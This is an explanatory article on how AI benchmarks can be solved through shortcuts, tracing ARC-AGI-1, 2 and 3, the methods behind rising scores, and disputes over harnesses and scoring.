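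To test whether models were using patterns in a benchmark's questions or general knowledge, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on some of the questions and tested it on the rest. Training raised its score on VSI-Bench from 25% to 43%, so the questions contained patterns it could learn. Training made little difference on MMMU, although GPT-4o could answer 52% of the multiple-choice questions without the picture, presumably from general knowledge.

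The consequences are more serious in medicine. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures and videos from six benchmarks, three of them medical. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and they often described details of pictures that weren't there. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public part of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the withheld part, it beat every leading model tested, and beat radiologists by more than 10%, without seeing any X-rays. The leading models did worse when told to guess than when left to assume that a picture was present, so testing models by telling them to guess can miss some of the clues they use.

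### How well repairs last

I-RAVEN was easy to repair because a program controlled every feature of every option. Questions from real exams and photographs are much harder to control. Brown and colleagues removed the 54% of VSI-Bench's questions with the most predictable answers. One model's score without the video fell from 45% to 32%, while its score with the video fell from 57% to 49%. The video now makes more difference to the score, but the model can still earn most of its marks without it.

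Filtering out the questions that one model can guess may also do little to stop a stronger model from guessing the rest. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38% right when it saw only the four answer options. Ovcharov removed the questions it could usually guess, and it scored 20% on the remaining 8,128, which is below chance. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of those right from the options alone.

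Part of GPT-5.6's advantage may come from knowing the law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do alone, and the correct option is "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option has "various" instead of "minor", and someone who knows the civil code can reject it without reading the question. The model might then have some of the knowledge the exam tests, but its score wouldn't show whether it could apply that knowledge to a case. Ovcharov found no such leak in a different law exam, whose options, such as "i and iii", meant nothing by themselves.

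Some designers have built tests on which models need the pictures to do well. On the benchmark introduced in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the picture lowers models' scores by 34 to 61 percentage points, even on the easiest version of the questions. But the answer format can make the picture unnecessary. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Google's Gemma4-31B scored 100% without pictures on one multiple-choice task about volume because the layout of the options revealed the answers.

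Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model, given the correct answer, decides whether the two match. They compared this with multiple choice on difficult maths problems, where a program can check answers exactly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the program and 0 is no better than chance, multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because it gave models credit for problems they couldn't solve without the options. Matching scored 0.97, even with a very small model as the judge. Matching removes the clues in the options but not those in the question, and a model can still guess short answers, as happens with some science problems.

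## ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles that many methods solved

In 2019, the year of the faulty RAVEN puzzles, François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, which had no answer options to compare. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids, each paired with a transformed version. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the answer square by square. Chollet made most of the puzzles by hand. If one program had generated them all, someone could have solved every puzzle by working out how that program operated.

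Systems of several very different kinds have since done well on the test, and researchers disagree about what their scores mean.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing equally well, one after three rounds and the other after 300. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition. The core of his formula is a ratio,

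generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

which he averages over many tasks at a fixed level of skill. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the new situations go beyond what the system has already met.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet designed the test to keep them constant. He listed the knowledge a solver may assume, gave every solver the same few examples, and made each puzzle follow a new rule. A higher score should then reflect more efficient learning.

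The ratio doesn't include computation, so a program that tries a hundred million rules on three examples counts as using only three examples. Chollet suggested that researchers could add computation, time and energy, but he thought that efficient use of information mattered most for the time being.

### One puzzle in full

The puzzle with the code name a85d4709 uses grids three squares wide and three high. Each row of the input has one grey square and two black ones. One of its worked examples looks like this:

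| Row | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Top | black, black, grey | green, green, green |
| Middle | black, grey, black | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| Bottom | grey, black, black | red, red, red |

The position of the grey square sets the colour of the whole row: red for left, yellow for middle and green for right. If the grey squares in a new grid are on the right, left and middle, from top to bottom, the answer is a green row, a red row and a yellow row. The size of the grid and every square in it must be correct. Grids in other puzzles can be up to 30 by 30. Chollet allowed three attempts, and later competitions allowed two.

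A few examples can't fully determine the rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) points out that a program written to produce new versions of this puzzle uses a rule about the left, middle and right thirds of a grid of any width. That rule fits all the examples, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. A good solver therefore needs to favor the rules that people find natural.

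Core knowledge priors are meant to ensure this. Chollet took them from research on what infants seem to understand, and they fall into four groups. The first concerns objects. Squares that touch or share a colour form a single object, which persists when partly covered and can affect another object by touching it. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it reaches a blue one. The second is acting towards a goal, as when a line turns at obstacles on its way to a target, though Chollet thought solvers might not need it. The third is counting and comparing small numbers, for example to find which shape appears most often. The last is simple geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and being inside or outside something. The puzzles use no language or facts about the world. Chollet admitted that psychologists don't know exactly what is innate, so his list might be wrong.

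*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Beger and colleagues cite an average human score of 64% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, which are somewhat easier. The organisers later added a semi-private set of 100 puzzles for testing commercial models. The set is unpublished, but its puzzles could leak because the companies' computers receive them during a test.

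### Searching for a program

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning method seemed able to approach the test. He suggested program search, which means finding a short program that reproduces the examples and running it on the new grid. A researcher would write a small programming language with commands such as "find the largest object" or "reflect", based on core knowledge. The computer would then combine these commands into candidate programs, keep those that worked on the examples, and submit the answers of the best three.

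Johan Wind won the first public competition, held in 2020 on the contest site Kaggle. He wrote a collection of grid operations by hand, and his program searched for a chain of them that turned each example input into its output. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles, running on ordinary processors without any trained AI model.

The number of possible chains limits this method. With 100 operations there are 10,000 chains of two, a million of three and 100 million of four, so a rule that takes six or seven steps is out of reach unless the program has a way to pick out promising chains. The method also depends heavily on Wind's judgment about which operations would be useful, much as Deep Blue depended on its engineers and grandmasters to decide which features of a chess position mattered.

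Each team's program solved a different selection of puzzles. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that has run the competition since 2024, reports that the 2020 teams together solved 49% of the private puzzles, all using some kind of brute-force program search. It concluded that a large fraction of the test was of little use for measuring general intelligence.

The 49% figure counts a puzzle as solved if any entry got it right. Nobody could have submitted that combination, because choosing the right entry for each puzzle requires knowing the answers. But a correct grid is very hard to produce by luck, so nearly half the puzzles had rules that at least one hand-built program could find. Over the next few years, the best score by a single entry rose only to about 33%.

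### Programs written by a language model

Large language models did much worse at first. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, scored 5% on the semi-private puzzles when it answered directly. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspected that it could do better if it wrote programs. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes how he showed the model each puzzle as pictures and as text, and asked it to reason about the rule and then write Python code to apply it. He did this about 5,000 times per puzzle. He then took the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o what they had produced, and collected about 3,000 attempts to fix them. He chose the most common answer among the programs that got all the examples right.

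After Greenblatt had worked on it for six days, this method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles. A version limited to 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43% on the semi-private set. Greenblatt estimated that he used over 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier entries.

Each doubling of the number of programs raised the score by about three percentage points. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million programs per puzzle, and ARC Prize estimated that beating the test this way would take over 100 million. Better instructions and the repair step greatly reduced the number needed. With his first set of instructions and no repairs, Greenblatt would have needed about 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%.

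Greenblatt argues that this method involved some learning as well as brute force. A few thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have learned something about each rule from the examples. The argument seems sound, and it counts against Chollet's claim at the time that language models don't learn anything new while answering. GPT-4o guided the search for programs roughly as AlphaGo's policy network guided the search for moves. But its guidance was poor if it needed thousands of attempts at a puzzle that many people solve in a few.

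### Training on the puzzle itself

The best entries in the 2024 Kaggle competition used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a task's worked examples before the model answers that task. In a typical version, the program hides the output of one example and trains the model to produce it from the others. It repeats this for each example, then gives the adjusted model the real question.

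A few examples are very little to train on, so the program makes more by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. The puzzle with the grey squares has four colours besides black. There are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 ways to replace these four with colours from the nine available, and each version can appear in eight orientations, which gives up to 24,192 variants with the same rule. Chollet had tried to choose puzzles for which nobody could easily generate new data, but these simple changes partly overcame that obstacle.

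A team called the ARChitects reached 53.5% on the private puzzles. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but couldn't win because it didn't publish its code. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize. The contest limited computing to roughly $10 for the whole set, about a thousandth of the $10,000 allowed on ARC Prize's public leaderboard.

Test-time training fits Chollet's definition of intelligence better than Wind's search does, because the model learns a skill from a handful of examples instead of searching through operations that a person wrote. It still benefits from human knowledge, since the programmer has to know that turning or recolouring a grid usually doesn't change the rule. ARC Prize found that writing programs and predicting the answer grid directly tend to solve different puzzles. By December 2024, a large combination of low-compute Kaggle entries could score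 81% on the private set.

### OpenAI's o3

That month ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Its predecessor, o1-preview, had scored 18% on the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3-preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. At the prices ARC Prize later used, the two runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while people solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

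The second figure makes o3 look like another brute-force method. OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked, but ARC Prize speculated that it also used search. In this account, the model explores many possible chains of reasoning, each a kind of program written in ordinary language, and another model judges which are promising.

But o3-preview didn't need a thousand attempts to do well. With six attempts, it scored higher than Greenblatt did with thousands of programs, and using 171 times as many attempts added only 12 points. It wrote about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt at both settings, so the extra money bought more attempts rather than longer ones. A single attempt may include a good deal of trial and error, but 56,000 tokens leave room to consider perhaps dozens of rules in any detail, which is closer to the number a person considers than to Wind's.

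OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the 400 public training puzzles. Chollet's rules allow this, since he published that set to teach solvers the format and the priors. But ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

Later models scored higher at much lower cost, bringing the benchmark close to saturation. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had exceeded 96% at $7.17 per puzzle, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93% at $1.88. They attribute much of the fall in cost since o3-preview to running fewer attempts at once.

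### Tiny networks

Models like o3 have trained on much of the public web, so it is hard to tell which part of that knowledge helps them with coloured grids. In 2025 several researchers built networks that had not been trained on web data. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. It starts with a rough answer and revises it up to 16 times, storing its intermediate work as a set of numbers. After training only on grid puzzles, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

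CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It looks for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids. Listing the colour of every square takes a lot of information, but if a rule generates each output from its input, the description needs only the inputs and the rule. A description that short should also generate the missing answer. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each on a gaming graphics card.

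*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports the cheapest result. In 2026 a programmer called mvakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one rented graphics card. The 67 cents covers both training the model and attempting all 400 public evaluation puzzles.

The network trained on many puzzles together, including the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles but not their answers. When mvakde trained it on each puzzle separately, the score fell from 44% to 20%, the same as CompressARC's, so more than half of it depended on what the puzzles have in common. According to mvakde, every concept in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set. Chollet had made each rule new, but had warned that the ideas behind the rules might overlap, which could allow shortcuts.

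Small networks don't necessarily learn from few examples either. According to McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the standard training for Jolicoeur-Martineau's network takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples each, or 576 million examples in total. Nearly all of them are variants or repeats of a small stock of puzzles. Mvakde also objects to calling the network a 7-million-parameter model, because it has over 100 million more numbers that store information about particular puzzles, making it more like a lookup table. In mvakde's own network, removing the numbers specific to each puzzle lowered the score to 24%.

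| Method | Year | Score | Test set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of hand-written operations | 2020 | about 20% | private | ordinary processors |
| GPT-4o answering directly | 2024 | 5% | semi-private | one attempt per puzzle |
| Programs written by GPT-4o | 2024 | 43% | semi-private | 2,048 programs per puzzle |
| Test-time training (ARChitects) | 2024 | 53.5% | private | roughly $10 in all |
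| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 2024 | 75.7% | semi-private | $26 per puzzle |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 2024 | 87.5% | semi-private | $4,560 per puzzle |
| CompressARC | 2025 | 20% | public | 20 minutes per puzzle |
| Small transformer (mvakde) | 2026 | 44% | public | 67 cents in all |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2026 | 96% | semi-private | $7.17 per puzzle |

Scores from different test sets aren't strictly comparable. One system in the 2024 competition scored 62.8% on the public puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, so the tiny networks might score lower on hidden puzzles than they do in the table.

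### Right answers from unintended rules

These scores don't show which rule a system used. To find out, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format. Its designers chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and wrote 30 puzzles about each. Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models from 2025 to give both the answer grid and the rule in words. They compared the results with unpublished data from an earlier study in which people had done the same. Both the models and the people had one attempt per puzzle.

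The models received each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. On these text versions, o3 got 77% right, compared with 73% for people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 60%, though Claude would have scored 72% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

The team then read the rules and sorted them by hand. A rule counted as intended if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, as unintended if it fitted the examples some other way, and as incorrect if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the solver has to delete the top and bottom objects in a grid. One person wrote almost exactly that. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the colours' code numbers, and deleting the first two. That rule worked on all the examples but failed on the new grid.

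An unintended rule can also give the right answer. Another puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least common colours, put the digits that stand for them in order and take the second smallest, which happened to be the middle colour. The designers had meant the digits as arbitrary labels, but the models used their order as a clue, an unintended one like the word "not" in the test of arguments.

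With access to Python tools, o3 got 76% of the puzzles right, but about 27% of those correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. People tended to describe shapes and objects, while the models more often wrote about cells, rows and values.

A model's stated rule might not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing each rule with the grid that came with it, and the two matched in over 90% of cases, including wrong answers. Sorting the rules into categories was also fairly reliable, with pairs of team members who independently judged the same 192 rules agreeing 85% of the time. But when the researchers ran 48 test cases three times, the model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

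The comparison with people is less certain because the earlier study collected rules only for correct answers, and about 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the human share would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the real gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

People also saw pictures, while the models saw digits. A person who had to solve the puzzles from rows of digits might look for numerical patterns too, but nobody has tested this. So the experiment is good evidence that a solver can produce a correct grid without using the intended rule, but weaker evidence that models are less inclined than people to think in terms of objects.

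### Wrong answers from the right rules

When the models were given pictures, they made the opposite error, often describing the intended rule but then failing to draw the answer. Without tools, o3 got only 6% of the picture puzzles right, compared with 29% when it could use Python to analyse the image.

| Model, with tools | Correct answers from text | Correct answers from pictures | Intended rules from pictures |
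|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | 24% |

Much of the trouble was visual. The models misjudged the size of grids, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours, and the researchers found such mistakes in 49% of o3's picture answers and 77% of Gemini's. Greenblatt had found the same problem with GPT-4o, which couldn't reliably read the colours in a picture of a grid larger than 12 by 12. Gemini grasped the idea in nearly a quarter of the puzzles, but someone who looked only at its picture scores would conclude that it almost never did.

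The three models were already old by late 2026. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. The researchers then asked them to use each puzzle's rule in five other tasks: write a program for it, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models passed all five tasks for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

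Some of that drop is to be expected, because a model that passed each part 90% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and the researchers didn't give the five parts to a comparison group of people, who would make mistakes too. More tellingly, models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke the same rule in another answer. On 50 new puzzles made for the study, they passed all five parts no more than 8% of the time.

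### The organisers' reading

ARC Prize considers ARC-AGI-1 a successful research tool. Language models grew enormously between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, yet their scores on the test rose only from 0% to 5%, while models approached the maximum score on many other benchmarks. Scores then jumped with a new kind of model that reasoned at length about each problem. ARC Prize called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks, but said o3 wasn't a general intelligence because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

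GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly and 43% in Greenblatt's setup, where it could write and check programs, with the same weights. The low early scores therefore partly reflected how people were using the models, and ability rose less abruptly from GPT-4o to o3 than the headline scores did.

The organisers' reading still holds up fairly well for general-purpose models. The same reasoning models soon improved sharply at mathematics and programming contests, so the jump on ARC-AGI-1 was an early sign of something broader than skill with grids. The ConceptARC results are also consistent with that reading, since nearly three quarters of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule. By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues credited such models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But they thought the models' reasoning remained tied to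 existing knowledge, and that training on similar puzzles might have inflated later scores.

The score means much less for specialised systems. Wind's program and mvakde's network can only solve grid puzzles, so a score of 44% from such a network is little evidence of any other ability. Chollet predicted in 2019 that a system with human-level scores would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it with Allen Newell's 1973 hope that progress in chess would lead to progress in thinking generally.

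## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: tests rebuilt against brute force

Together, hand-built search programs had solved nearly half of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the coloured grids but left out puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Its rules also take more steps. A solver may have to apply several changes in order, or work out what a symbol stands for. For instance, a small legend in one corner might show which colour to give a shape with two holes.

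Extra steps hamper a search program much more than a person, because each one multiplies the number of sequences of steps the program has to try. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The organisers had more than 400 people with no training try the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to make sure that all of them were solvable.

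ARC-AGI-2 worked at first. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in the paper that introduced the test, although a preview of o3 had reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. But scores on ARC-AGI-2 were above 90% within 20 months.

| Date | System | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | hidden |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% | hidden |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | hidden |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% | hidden |
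| December 2025 | Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | 75% | public |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | hidden |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% | hidden |

Chollet and colleagues report that the 24% entry cost only 20 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) gives the scores for Opus 4.5 and Poetiq, a startup whose software makes a language model check and revise its own answers. A few weeks later, Poetiq switched to a newer model and reached 75% for under $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about two points of each other in ARC Prize's *Results*, so the benchmark no longer separated them.

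Contest entries have to run on limited hardware without internet access. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams still passed the 85% target in 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the leaderboard shown during the contest. Several copies of an open language model each write and test programs for a puzzle, and another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The run took twelve hours on four modest graphics cards, an average of three minutes for each of the contest's 240 hidden puzzles. That is less time than people take, and far too little to generate the roughly 8,000 programs per puzzle that Greenblatt had GPT-4o write for ARC-AGI-1. The method is still program search, but the model's programs are now good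 enough that it needs far fewer of them.

The older kind of search still solved some puzzles after the revision. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network that searches for short programs using hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at about 30 seconds of processor time each. In 2020, Johan Wind's search had solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles, so the new puzzles were harder to brute-force, though perhaps by less than the organisers had hoped.

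### Puzzles made by the million

ARC Prize's main worry about ARC-AGI-2 became that a model can practise on very similar puzzles even when the test puzzles are private. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could arrange this. The developer asks a model to invent and solve new puzzles in the same style, uses a program to check the solutions, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the cycle. After millions of puzzles, most of the rules in the private set would closely resemble ones the model had already practised, so it would need little of the on-the-spot learning that the test is meant to measure.

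The organisers believe something like this has happened to both grid tests, whether or not the developers intended it. Their evidence comes from checking the score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store each colour as a digit, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The model received only the digits, and its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code, yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and to magenta as 6.

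So the model had certainly encountered ARC puzzles and could recognise the format. The evidence that it was trained on millions of synthetic puzzles is weaker, because the colour code also appears in public papers and software about the test, which are probably in the training data of any model trained on the web. Other results show that such training helps. NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, openly trained a fairly small model on synthetic puzzles. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, so by his definition a high score after that much training shows less intelligence than the same score without it. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this training the leading models have had.

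ARC Prize concluded that hidden tasks have to differ in kind from anything developers can see and copy, and it designed the next test accordingly.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things.

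In one public game, ls20, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates or recolours the symbol, and every route has to fit within an energy budget, which the player can top up at single-use refuelling stations. Players start without knowing any of these rules. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, so a player who passes a level without understanding it will usually get stuck soon afterwards.

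This design partly fixes a flaw in the grid puzzles, where a solver could find an unintended rule that fitted all the examples and never learn that it was wrong. In a game, the solver's next move may expose the mistake.

ARC Prize also took several steps against workarounds:

- A program pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and the designers rejected games in which it got past any level after the first. More generally, random play had to succeed less than once in 10,000 tries. The first level is a tutorial and may be easier. In ls20, random play wins it once in 355 tries.
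- To check that two games really differed, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. If it could, the games were probably too alike.
- Only 25 games are public, and they are easier than the 110 hidden ones, which mostly work in other ways. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games because every game met this standard. Most individuals do less well, and OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

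### Counting moves

A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves the player makes, because a player who blindly tries everything will make a lot of them. For each level, the organisers take the number of moves made by a middling player among the people who finished it. The model's score for the level is

(human moves ÷ model's moves)².

If the person needed 10 moves and the model needed 100, the ratio is 10%, which is squared to give a score of 1%. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%. Using fewer moves than the person earns a small bonus, capped so that one lucky exploit can't distort the result.

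Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

| Level | Human moves | Model's moves | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 5 |

Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%, even though it finished three of the five levels. The overall result is the average over all games.

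To save money, official runs stop a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A model that needs 100 moves where humans need 10 would therefore be cut off at 50 and get nothing for the level. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model that is slow on one presumably loses the chance to try the next.

The rule makes low scores look worse than they would on a simple count of completed levels. When the benchmark appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. A model that completed only the first of five levels in every game, using four times as many moves as a person, would score about 0.4%. These models still did very badly, because the first level is a tutorial that random play can sometimes complete.

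ARC Prize later reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which still scored under 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Sometimes a model identified what a move did but didn't derive a general rule from it. Sometimes it mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished a level without learning anything that helped on the next.

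### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose very quickly after that and began to depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and turns during a test.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
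| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The dispute started when OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, couldn't play simple puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the failure to the harness. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could look back at no more than about 42 pictures.

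OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize used a bare harness, the software around a model, because people can build their own intelligence into that software, and the test is supposed to measure the model's. The organisers had also seen how poorly harnesses can transfer. They hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using three public games, then tried these on the other public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Using the same plain set-up for every company also makes the scores comparable.

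But OpenAI's settings contain no advice about games. Chollet accepted them in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but said that general settings were fair if they weren't developed for the test and every customer could use them. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

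Chollet's distinction seems right. A person taking the test remembers what they were thinking one move ago, so a test of learning that erases a model's thoughts after each move partly measures how well the model copes without that memory. The standard score is still useful because it shows how well a model manages with the notes it chooses to keep. It also lets readers compare models under the same conditions, which the other column doesn't. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but Astra is slightly ahead with the companies' own settings.

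Confusing the two columns leads to bad comparisons. The Decoder's headline compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with 30.2% for Opus 5, which seems to be an official score on the harder hidden games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that in September many outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With the same standard harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

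TNW credits the harness with the result. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% with the memory settings on and its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning and the standard harness. That shows how much memory matters, but it doesn't show that the model was unimportant, since Sol had the same two kinds of help in July and scored 38.3% on easier games.

### Writing the rules as a program

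To do well, a player has to learn how the game works in very few moves. The clearest account of how a machine can do this comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, which describes a harness that makes a language model write down the rules of a game as a program. Researchers call such a program an executable world model, because it can be run to predict what will happen. The work goes in four steps:

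1. The model makes some moves, then writes a program that takes the current state of the game and a move, and predicts the next state.
2. The harness replays every past move through the program and lists each prediction that was wrong. The model corrects the program until it fits the whole history.
3. The model picks a goal, such as reaching the target or testing something it doesn't understand yet. A search then tries sequences of moves inside the program, at no cost in real moves, until one reaches the goal.
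4. The harness plays the sequence one move at a time and compares the result with the prediction. At the first difference, it cancels the remaining moves and returns to the model.

In the game ls20, for example, a program predicted that the key the player was carrying would stay orange. The key turned blue, so the model added a rule to the program that one of the markers changes the key's colour.

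With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games. Across all levels, it used 57% as many moves as the human baseline. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming harness, where it could also write notes and run code.

Zeng and colleagues then removed one part at a time and tested each version with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten public games that take people the most moves.

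| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replaying of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for a plan | 59.2% |
| No comparison with predictions during play | 52.4% |

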